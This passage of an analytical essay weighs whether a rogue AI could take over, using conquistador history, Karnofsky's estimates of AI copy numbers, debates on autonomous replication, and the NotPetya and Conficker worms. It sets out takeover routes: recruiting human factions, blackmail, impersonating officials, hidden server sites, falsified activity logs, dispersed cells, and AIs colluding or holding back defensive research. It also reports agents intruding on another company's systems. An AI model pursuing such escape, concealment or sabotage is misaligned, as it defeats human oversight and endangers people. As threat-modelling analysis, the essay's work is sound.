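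Kokotajlo doubts that technology is enough to explain Spain's success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest mostly to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for a century, and Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. He again imagines AI working through a human faction, and in this version the AI advisers become the real rulers once their side has won. He does not expect a war of humans against robots.

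The thought experiment is open to doubt. Tlaxcala already had a large army and a strong motive, and by Hassig's account it lacked only a way to break the Mexica line. Five hundred Tlaxcaltecs with horses, steel and cannon might have achieved much without Cortés. If so, technology explains more than Kokotajlo allows, though a few hundred people could still carry that technology.

### Disease, local wars and failed expeditions

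Several readers told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three histories. In the *Predictions questions about conquistadors* exercise, he put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50, mainly because Cortés had controlled the empire for months before the disease arrived. But that control had collapsed by the time smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, so those months are better evidence that the Spaniards could seize power than that they could keep it. A commenter objected that a nineteenth-century historian lacked many of the documents now available.

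Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett disagreed partly about how much power a society loses when it loses its people. Kokotajlo thought that even a 90 per cent loss of strength would leave an empire vastly larger than its attackers. Barnett replied, in effect, that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people can no longer coordinate and so loses nearly all its power. Losses in 1521 were far below 90 per cent, but Barnett's mechanism still fits, because the deaths of two rulers in six months harmed coordination more than the number of dead would suggest.

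Kokotajlo's better reply is the example of Afonso, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. But Afonso wanted much less, since he set out to hold ports rather than govern the empires behind them.

The fall of Tenochtitlan can also be seen as largely a victory of some indigenous states over others. Hassig thinks indigenous leaders probably commanded whenever large forces fought. A commenter on Kokotajlo's follow-up argued that Cortés and Pizarro brought down new and very unpopular empires with local allies' help, and that the Spaniards did much worse against the more fragmented Maya. Kokotajlo answered that people have lost once they have no realistic chance of expelling the invader, even if full control takes decades.

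Cortés's indigenous allies also lost, in the sense that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled them too. But his thousand men could not have subjugated the allies alone. More Spaniards kept arriving, and by 1595 the indigenous population had fallen by more than half on most estimates. An AI that won with human allies would likewise have to gain power relative to them before it could rule them.

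Selection bias is a harder problem for the argument. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking, arguing that the three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also says he predicted that a third case must exist and then found Afonso. But the cases are not independent if Pizarro was copying Cortés, and nobody in the exchange counted the expeditions that failed. Narváez, for example, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. The same commenter noted that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and less in China. The precedents are enough for Kokotajlo to rebut someone who calls such conquests impossible, but they don't establish how likely such conquests are.

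### What a rogue AI could offer people

The recruits that would matter most to a rogue AI may be groups like Tlaxcala, an organised state with its own soldiers that was losing to a stronger neighbour and lacked one particular ability. A present-day equivalent might be a rebel army that would win its civil war if it could read the government's messages. The AI could show that it could help by providing a free sample of those messages, which the rebels could check in an afternoon, whereas Tlaxcala needed three weeks of fighting to learn what Spanish weapons could do.

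A rogue AI could also pay freelancers who believe they are working for an ordinary company, or threaten to publish an official's private messages. If it took over a minister's email and telephone, it might issue orders in his name, as Cortés did through Moctezuma, until somebody met the minister in person. A few well-placed helpers could be more useful than thousands of others, since Cortés gained a city with the help of one man, Ixtlilxochitl.

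Mistrust would deter many people from helping a rogue AI. They could not enforce its promises once it had taken power, and they could read about what happened to Spain's allies. But the Tlaxcaltecs did not need to trust Cortés much to side with him, as long as they preferred him to the Mexica. An AI could also pay its helpers in advance. So mistrust would probably deter people with comfortable lives more than people who are already desperate.

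The risk of exposure may be a tighter limit. Cortés recruited openly, but a rogue AI might have to hide, and any helper who knows what it is could report it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each such helper has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The AI would then have about a 55 per cent chance of keeping its secret for a year with five helpers, and about a 1 in 400 chance with fifty. While it needed to hide, it could therefore recruit widely only among people who didn't know whom they were working for.

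Governments can also make better offers, such as a pardon, police protection or more money, and they can threaten prison. The Mexica tried to win over other native kingdoms after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan, calling on all of them to unite against the invaders. As McCaa recounts, Maxixcatzin persuaded Tlaxcala to refuse. The Mexica had been fighting Tlaxcala for years, which probably weakened their appeal. A government would presumably do better with people it had treated well. Helpers who join for money, as some of Narváez's men did, may also leave if they are offered more.

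Finally, the helpers would have power over the AI. Spaniards could eat local food and live anywhere in Mexico, but an AI needs chips and electricity, and a militia that houses its servers can switch them off once the war is won. The AI would remain vulnerable to this until it had what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a site where it could run its own hardware out of people's reach.

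## Counting AI copies against the human population

An AI can increase its numbers by copying a file, provided it has hardware to run the copies, whereas Cortés had to rely on Tlaxcala's soldiers. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, based the best-known comparison of human and AI totals on this ability to copy in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022). He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. He uses "defeat" to mean that people end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

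Earlier arguments for the same conclusion mostly relied on superintelligence, an AI so much more capable than people that it could invent decisive weapons or manipulate almost anyone. In Karnofsky's argument, the AIs are only about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, and the danger comes from how many of them there would be.

### From one training run to 300 million copies

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky compares this with Windows, which cost Microsoft vastly more to develop than it costs a user to run. Whoever had enough computing power to train the first human-level AI could therefore use that power to run a great many copies.

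His numbers come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and run a transformative AI. He supposes that such a system arrives fairly early, around 2036, takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train, and needs 10^14 operations per second to run:

*10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years*

That is enough to run 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6 per cent of it (he gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent). They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one. He thinks their number could quickly grow from there to billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less.

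The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and the changes do not all point the same way.

| Change to Karnofsky's estimate | Result | Share of working-age population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 317 million copies | 6% |
| Each copy needs ten times as much computing | 32 million copies | 0.6% |
| Running copies uses the hardware half as efficiently as training did | 158 million copies | 3% |
| Copies work all day and night, and people work 2,000 hours a year | Labour of 1.4 billion people | 28% |

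Karnofsky's estimate of the computing needed to run each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but he notes that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies, because training would also take more computing. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. The developer's machines could run about 950 million copies if they needed four months for those 10^30 operations, or about 160 million if they needed two years.

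Readers of the essay asked what would happen if training used up the developer's whole budget. Karnofsky answered that a company that had raised money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had succeeded, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. Another reader suggested that an AI that had to keep learning while it worked might repeatedly need a large fraction of its training compute. That would sharply reduce the number of copies, and the estimate does not account for it.

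Karnofsky considers whether AIs in the hands of many companies and governments would balance one another. He thinks they would not if the AIs shared aims that differ from people's and were willing to cooperate: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth would be right to worry about them, and should worry about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

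### Copies on other people's machines

Karnofsky's 317 million copies are a nominal figure, just as humanity's billions are. The copies would begin in a data centre on Earth, on chips the developer owns and with power the developer can cut, whereas the people on that other planet presumably have their own farms and power stations. If a contest began the day after training ended, the AI could use only as many copies as it could keep running once people had noticed the problem.

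A comparison can also easily count the same hardware twice. A data centre with a million chips appears in any total of humanity's compute. If the comparison also counts the copies running there as the AI's population, the data centre adds to both sides. A more careful count would credit the chips to people until they can no longer switch them off, and to the AI after that.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging the servers, but he thinks this should give people little comfort because a large population of AIs could probably find somewhere safe from shutdown. In the scenario he considers a reasonable default, companies use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable. The AIs mostly behave well as their numbers grow, and people keep using them despite scattered incidents. But most of the servers are in a few places, which people could attack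 or shut down if a rebellion became obvious. The AIs would therefore need one or more "AI headquarters" where they could run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

He describes several ways to get one. Human allies could buy the property and rent the servers in their own names, so that the headquarters looked like any other business. AIs that already operated drones and other weapons for an army might be able to defend some territory, or a government might agree to protect them. The AIs could also stay where they were and falsify the evidence of their activity, so that a company's servers appeared to be working on its products. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI concluded that agents there might have been able to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps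 working on its own and no person knows about it, and might have had a reason to do so.

A site leased in an ally's name also needs somebody to pay for the chips, take delivery of them, connect enough electricity and replace the parts that fail, and anyone who notices must be kept from acting on it. Karnofsky thinks the secrecy could eventually end. Once the site had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today, and they might still not know the full extent of the threat.

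Karnofsky also suggests that a headquarters could hold a huge population of AI copies in a small space, perhaps underground, but its electricity supply would limit their number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy needs, and assuming perfect efficiency, each H100 could run ten copies. So 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips and 44 gigawatts, which is more than Britain's average electricity consumption. A 10-megawatt site, which might pass for an ordinary factory, could hold about 7,000 chips and run 70,000 copies. If chips became ten times as efficient by 2036, it could run 700,000.

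Seven hundred thousand skilled workers with one purpose could be very dangerous, but there would be only one of them for every 7,000 people of working age. The AIs could have several such sites, but each one would give people another chance to find them. Most of the copies in Karnofsky's comparison are ones people could switch off, and far fewer would run in a hidden headquarters.

Karnofsky expects that once the AIs' headquarters went on the offensive, people would struggle to get value from their own servers and AI-controlled robots, since any of these might join the other side. If people switched off the other AIs to protect themselves, an economy that had handed much of its work to AIs would lose a large part of its output.

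He also does not think people would be safe if they ran very few human-level AIs. That would leave a great deal of computing power that anyone could rent to run copies. Carl Shulman, who discussed the essay with him, describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could hack enough servers to run a few copies, recruit some helpers and, with little competition for the hardware, rent more machines under cover of a financial trading business.

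It is also uncertain how soon people would react. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of winning. A reader replied that citizens in a civil war have competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to unite against it. The reader thought this was only a modest objection, given humanity's poor record of coordinating on global problems.

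### What copies need besides chips

In Joe Carlsmith's analysis, a power-seeking AI would need compute, money, infrastructure, human labour and coordination, among other things. Karnofsky's calculation covers only compute, which the AI has only as long as its owners allow.

Money seems the easiest of the other resources to get. Karnofsky points out that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. But multiplying a trader's present salary by 300 million would overestimate the copies' total income, because traders profit from other people's mistakes, which are limited in number. The first thousand copies would probably earn much more each than the last hundred million.

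Laboratories and factories are harder to multiply than AI copies. A copy can read every paper on a virus in a day, but it still has to wait for cells to grow in a dish, and a million copies that share one laboratory have to take turns. With simulations and better planning, they might need far fewer experiments than people do. Even so, the number of laboratories and factories would limit what the AIs could build long before the number of copies did.

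Human labour would matter most at the start, when there were too few robots to unload lorries and repair machines. The AI would have to recruit people, as Cortés did, and every helper could expose it.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate. He sees no great practical difficulty, since AIs could open their own email accounts and write to one another. OpenAI's agents did cooperate during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. It is harder to say whether AIs would have the same aims. One reader argued that if powerful AIs pursue their aims to extremes, even a very small difference between two systems might end their cooperation. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that shared aims seemed reasonably likely if developers built all the systems with very similar methods.

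Identical copies would be more likely to agree than an army of 300 million different people, but unlike those people, they would all share the same weaknesses. A false message that deceived one copy would probably deceive the rest, and investigators who learnt how one copy hid its payments would know what to look for in all of them.

### Surviving on a small share of the world's chips

A 2024 debate on the AI Alignment Forum was about rogue AI that only needs to keep itself running. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that people paid too little attention to this threat and called for a non-proliferation treaty. Such an AI would open an account with a cloud provider, pay for a machine, install a copy of itself there and repeat the process. If a chip costs $1 an hour, an AI that can reliably earn more than that with it can keep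 multiplying until something stops it. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought people might never get rid of an AI that could also adapt to avoid detection.

A critic in the debate doubted that these agents could become powerful, because they would operate on the fringes of society and constantly have to evade people trying to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. Doing more work would also make them easier to detect. Another participant thought that agents skilled at hacking might steal the compute, and could end up with more than the companies had.

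Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked on METR's tests of AI agents, took a position between these. He thought that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried, but he did not claim that they could get 5 per cent of the world's AI chips. He thought the world could deny them most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over who received the newer and better chips.

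Wijk gives practical reasons for expecting the AIs to survive. Shops and small firms around the world sell or rent powerful chips with minimal identity checks, and another participant had just rented 24 H100s without any check. The AIs could pay people to buy chips over the counter or set up fake start-ups to order them. If the United States and its allies started confiscating chips, some other country might keep laxer rules. The AIs could put the machines in ordinary office buildings and divide themselves into dozens or hundreds of cells, with different security arrangements so that discovering one would not expose the others. Wijk compares them to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have found very hard to eliminate. None of this would require superhuman ability, though he thinks much of it would be challenging.

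He also roughly estimated how large a cell might be. A very large model, of about 10 terabytes, would need some 160 H100s and, with ordinary data-centre connections between the machines, could produce perhaps 15,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If each agent used 50 tokens per second, a figure assumed here for illustration, the cell could run 300 agents, and a hundred such cells could run 30,000.

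At Segerie's illustrative price of $1 per chip per hour, each cell would cost $1.4 million a year to run, and a hundred cells would cost $140 million. That is about $4,700 a year per agent, much less than a skilled person earns. But one commenter on Segerie's post pointed out that legitimate companies would be running similar agents for profit. Their competition would push down the price of an agent's work and push up the price of computing until the two were nearly equal. A rogue AI that also had to pay for secrecy would then run at a loss, unless it stole its money or its machines.

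Even if rogue AI agents were shut out of most chips, their strength relative to the people searching for them would depend on how many chips those people used for the search. If the agents held 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, people could match them by using about 1 per cent of the remaining chips, which seems well within their power. The rogue agents would gain the advantage only if chip owners were slow to release even that much, or if people could not trust the AI systems running on those chips to search honestly.

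### Chips and agents in 2026

Karnofsky imagined a single human-level system appearing around 2036, so his estimate assumes that the AI population arrives all at once, after one training run. The actual population has grown gradually across several competing companies. By 2026 these companies were already running large numbers of agents, though people still disagreed about whether any agent matched a human worker across all tasks.

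The figures for 2026 are not good enough to redo his arithmetic, which requires the number of AI chips in the world and the number that one human-level agent uses. Analysts can estimate the total number of chips from sales. There is no agreed value for the number per agent, because agents differ greatly in size and in how much they compute before they act, and because analysts would first have to agree on which systems count as human-level.

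A million H100s could run 10 million copies if each needed as much compute as Karnofsky assumes, or about 1.9 million agents with the large model in Wijk's calculation. Running 317 million copies would take between about 32 million and 169 million H100s, or fewer chips of a newer type, which could not do other work at the same time.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms, roughly one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 317 million. The 30,000 excludes Anthropic's other platforms, its customers' agents and every other company, so the number of agents in the world must have been much larger. But an agent can count as running while it waits for a program to finish, so 30,000 agents need not do the work of 30,000 people.

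Anthropic started these agents, paid for their computing and could stop them. As long as that remains true, they are a large resource on the human side.

### Whose side AIs count on

Karnofsky assumes that all the AIs are on one side, and no other assumption changes the totals as much. If only a tenth of his 317 million copies went rogue and the rest kept working for people, humans would lead by nine to one in AI labour alone. But if people could not tell which copies were loyal, they might have to switch off every copy they could reach. The rogue tenth, if it had a safe site, would then face no AI opposition.

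Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people would have strong AIs too. He was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI named Consensus-1 comes to control the world and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in people's buildings.

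Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these defences would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others where nobody is immune, and after such a cut would infect fewer than one, so outbreaks would die out. The factors are guesses, and an engineered disease could be worse than measles. But Buterin's argument does not require the defences to work perfectly, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful.

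Buterin makes a similar argument about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would discover many flaws, but if such tools are widely available, programmers can find the flaws before they release their software. A person facing a brilliant manipulator could use a slightly less brilliant AI of their own to analyse its claims. He says these arguments hold only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local forces that provide physical security, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and does not dominate people's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

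Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario's bad ending nobody has learnt how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company thinks it has. Its AIs then absorb its rivals or drive them out of business, so no friendly second-strongest AI is left to install the filters. He conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, but still thought the outlook grim once a company and its government had come to trust a deceptive superintelligence. He also argued that defence alone would not be enough, since France might protect its power grid from hacking and still face an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

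How far behind the friendly AIs are would matter too. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lag would be too much. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought it would be acceptable, since an AI would need years to build the physical means for a takeover. Buterin had earlier explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours why the same lag can leave a larger or smaller gap in capability. The ratio between AIs stays the same if they all improve at a steady exponential rate, but a small lead grows if the rate itself rises. For example, an AI that is six months behind has half the leader's capability when capability doubles every six months, but only one sixty-fourth when it doubles every month.

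Abram Demski raised a different problem, that people would be relying on AIs to develop the defences. If the best AIs were allied, they could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor version. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. Kokotajlo thought the AI could get away with it by funding plenty of impressive projects and leaving out the few that would work. People would disagree about whether the omissions were sinister, as they do today about AI companies' conduct. He accepted that things would be different if a company's whole staff distrusted the AI and wanted those defences.

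In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would not make deals with people instead, since a single AI that changed sides could report all the others. People can offer contracts that courts will uphold, while the AIs' promises to one another are less credible because they are planning to lie and break the law. Davidson noted that revolutionaries often turn on each other. An AI might also settle for a modest payment if additional resources were worth less and less to it.

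Finnveden favoured offering such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a credible offer of a large share of all future resources would work, he thought people were less than 50 per cent likely to make one. A few individuals could promise an AI money, but they would struggle to give it legal rights that others could not later take away. The AIs might arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on the others' promises. Thane Ruthenis was more pessimistic and argued that people could never enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them as soon as people stopped being useful to it.

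Davidson's argument is stronger the more the AIs differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups of AIs are plotting together and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is about 33 per cent if the groups decide independently, but 80 per cent if they are so alike that they all make the same choice. Demski thought AIs might be very alike, because even hundreds of companies would train them with similar methods on similar data. Buying AIs from five suppliers may therefore give a government much less protection than it would if the AIs decided independently.

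A report would also have to be believable. Finnveden thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, people would probably be unable to judge which of them were telling the truth about the others. Davidson replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's systems, though he granted that a careful AI would avoid leaving any. If two AIs accused each other and the evidence was unclear, a government with only a few hours to decide might well switch off both, including the honest one.

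## Two computer worms and what control of a machine is worth

An AI that could not rent enough chips might break into other people's computers to use theirs. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but human-written attacks have a longer record, and researchers have tracked some of the machines involved for years. Two of the best-documented attacks used worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without anyone having to open a file. In 2017 the NotPetya worm disabled the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected at least five million machines and left nearly all of them working.

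Conficker's controllers got into about a hundred times as many machines as Maersk had to rebuild after NotPetya, but they made very little use of them. The people who released NotPetya never controlled Maersk's ships or cranes.

### Maersk without its computers

NotPetya's main target was Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying could not restore the files. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Halstead and Righetti (2026) write in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that its designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world.

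The worm struck Maersk on 27 June 2017. It spread to ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries, according to *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk’s global cyber attack* by Deloitte, which helped with the recovery. On the day of the attack, Fortune (2017) relayed a Dutch broadcaster's report that the worm had hit 17 terminals run by Maersk's port company, including two in Rotterdam. The ships, cranes and staff were unharmed. A crane driver could still lift a container, but might have no way to look up which ship or lorry it belonged on.

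SecurityWeek reported that staff coordinated the work by hand. According to Supply Chain Dive, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had lost only 20 per cent of its volume while it operated essentially without IT. The Belgian trade magazine Computable inferred that staff handled the other 80 per cent entirely by hand. That figure is probably too high, because some systems came back within a week. Volume also overstates how much control Maersk kept, since a ship already at sea would continue to its next port even if the booking system was down.

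Computable also reports that a Maersk ship docks every fifteen minutes with about 20,000 containers on board, which cannot be right as it stands. That would come to some 700 million containers a year, close to the total for all the world's ports, but Maersk handled only about one container in seven. The average ship must have carried far fewer, or unloaded only part of its cargo at each stop.

The accounts of the recovery differ too. Snabe said that Maersk had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, which would normally take six months. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes him as calling the machines "new", but SecurityWeek says the company reinstalled software on them, so he may have meant freshly set up rather than newly bought. Deloitte counts more than 60,000 infected PCs and says the rebuild took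 five weeks. Both timelines could be true if Maersk was working again after ten days but took five weeks to finish the rebuild. Smith (2017), in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, reported that the company was reopening its "key applications" on 3 July, six days after the attack.

The cost estimates are closer together. In its second-quarter report, Maersk expected a loss of $200 million to $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. ITPro puts the cost at $250 million or more, and Deloitte cites a reported $300 million in lost revenue. That was about 1 per cent of Maersk's annual revenue. Most of these figures come from Maersk or its contractor, and both had some reason to present the recovery as a triumph.

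Maersk might have recovered from NotPetya much more slowly without a power cut in Ghana. To rebuild its network, it needed a working domain controller, a server that lists a network's users and machines and decides who may log in to what. A company can reinstall a PC in an hour, but it needs a surviving copy to restore that list. One copy had survived because the power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived, and staff had to transport it by air. SmarterMSP, a trade blog, retells this from the journalist Andy Greenberg's reporting. The story is less certain than the counts of machines, but it fits how such networks work. Domain controllers copy changes to one another, so a worm that can reach one can usually reach them all.

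The attackers gained hardly anything from disrupting Maersk. They did not control where its ships went, and Maersk did not believe that any customer or business data had been exposed, according to *NonPetya ransomware forced Maersk to reinstall 4000 servers, 45000 PCs*. The attackers may have frightened other companies out of doing business in Ukraine, but they could have done that without knowing that Maersk was a victim.

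Ten days is also close to a best case. Deloitte alone sent more than 130 people, and its own computers worked. Maersk could buy equipment, book flights and phone customers because most of the world had escaped the worm. A company that lost its systems at the same time as its suppliers, bank and consultants would have far less help.

### Conficker's idle machines

Conficker infected computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. One security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. On the afternoon of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to enter one research network, and by nine the next morning the rate was 115,000 an hour. These figures come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland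 Security based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm.

Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. An employee of the security company F-Secure put the peak at 15 million. Others thought that too high, but nearly everyone put the number above five million. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, estimated about seven million in October 2009. The estimates vary because researchers could see only the internet addresses that infected machines connected from, and the number of addresses doesn't match the number of machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) counted 223 million addresses in the records for 2009. A German customer's address typically changed every day, so one infected PC could appear under hundreds of addresses in a year, whereas in India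 many machines shared an address.

A worm's creators need some way to send orders to the machines it has infected. Each day, every machine infected with Conficker generated the same new list of 250 website names and tried to visit them. The worm's creators could generate the list in advance, register one of the names and leave instructions there. The machines accepted only instructions that carried the creators' digital signature, so a rival gang could not take them over by registering a name first.

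Researchers took the worm apart and learnt to produce the same list of names. A security firm called Support Intelligence began registering the names at its own expense. The security company FireEye had tried the same thing a few months earlier against Srizbi, a network of hijacked machines that sent spam. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer afford the registrations, and the controllers regained control of the machines.

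This time the registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com and .org, agreed to block the names themselves. They met in Atlanta in early February 2009 with Microsoft, security researchers, the FBI and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system. ICANN waived its fees, and the Chinese registry agreed to block the .cn names. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, its members had already registered every name on the lists for the next ten days. Many of the members were volunteers working nights and weekends. By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list. The Rendon Group found that the US government contributed little.

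The worm's creators responded within weeks with a new version that, from 1 April, would choose from 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate. Some wanted a court order first, but the great majority agreed.

The longer list helped the worm's authors less than its size suggests. It multiplied the defenders' work by 200, but each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. A single name that escaped the block would reach only about 1 per cent of the machines on a given day, and they would have needed about 70 unblocked names to reach half of the machines. Under the old system, one name could reach them all. The more serious change was that infected machines could now pass updates directly to one another, which no registry could block.

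Asghari and colleagues stress that the task was uneven, because the attackers needed only one name and the defenders had to block every one. If the defenders missed one name in 10,000, they would have had only about a 47 per cent chance of blocking 250 names a day for a month without a slip. They slipped twice, on 10 and 17 March. That month, the attackers moved nearly a million machines to the new version.

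They then did very little with the machines. In early April they used the upgraded ones to install a program that frightened people into buying fake anti-virus software for $50 to $100. It was designed to remove itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group thinks the worm's authors had probably given a criminal group access to the machines, and it found no sign of new orders after that.

But the machines remained infected. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reported more than five million in January 2011, and Asghari and colleagues still found nearly a million after six years. After the peak, the number fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, and the national centres that several governments set up to help people clean their computers made no visible difference. Rodney Joffe, the working group's director, called the operation "a complete success" but added that "unfortunately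 the patient died", according to Help Net Security's *Conficker*.

It is hard to tell how much of this inactivity the working group caused. The worm's creators may have been frightened by the publicity or waiting for a customer. The Rendon Group remarks that they did not seem to have tried their hardest. In April they could still reach the upgraded machines, which were passing updates among themselves, but they chose to do nothing worse than sell fake software. The blocked domain names are therefore a good explanation for the idleness of the machines that had not been upgraded, which were the large majority, but not for that of the upgraded ones.

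### An owner's loss and an attacker's gain

| | NotPetya at Maersk | Conficker |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 49,000 rebuilt | At least 5 million infected |
| Owners' loss | $250–300 million | Small for most owners |
| Machines the attackers put to use | None known | About a million, for a month |
| Attackers' income | None known | $72 million at most, probably far less |

Maersk lost between $5,000 and $6,000 for every machine it had to rebuild. There is no comparable figure for what Conficker's controllers earned, but the revenue of the fake anti-virus business sets an upper limit. In 2011 the FBI and foreign police forces arrested several people connected with that business, which had taken $72 million from nearly a million buyers. Most of those sales must have come from elsewhere, since Conficker had only about a million upgraded machines and few of their owners can have paid. Even if Conficker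 had earned the whole $72 million, that would be only about $14 for each of five million machines.

The ratio between $5,000 and $14 has little significance, because a home PC in 2009 is very different from a shipping company's server in 2017. But the two attacks do show that the owner's loss and the attacker's gain can vary independently. The loss depends on what the owner was doing with the machine and how soon it can be replaced, while the gain depends on what the attacker can make the machine do before somebody stops it.

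A count of infected machines would have been a poor measure of either. The attackers compromised Maersk's computers but had no way to run a shipping line with them. In February 2009, Conficker's controllers lost the ability to direct most of its machines, although the number of infections hardly changed. The owners mostly went on using these machines as before, though they had less reason to trust them because the worm switched off Windows updates and anti-virus software. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the addresses in GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous network, also appeared in Conficker's records (6 per cent when they compared the records day by day).

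An attack that gains nothing can still change the balance between people and an AI. In the invented example near the start, an attack that cut people's 2.85 usable units of compute by a fifth, as NotPetya cut Maersk's volume, would deprive them of 0.57 units, nearly four times what they lost to the hijacking. To do that, the attack would have to disrupt everyone mobilising compute against the AI, not just one company.

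### GovAI's estimate of AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked how much AI would add to the damage worms do. They consider people who use AI to build a worm, but not an AI that acts on its own.

They think the hardest part of building a worm like NotPetya is finding what they call an "elite exploit", a way to run one's own code with high privileges on widely used software without the user having to do anything. The US National Security Agency had developed some, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017. WannaCry used them in May and NotPetya in June. Lone hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, but better security has since put such attacks beyond most of them.

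Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, so Maersk bore roughly 3 per cent of NotPetya's total. They think worst-case versions of either worm could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that halted it after seven hours.

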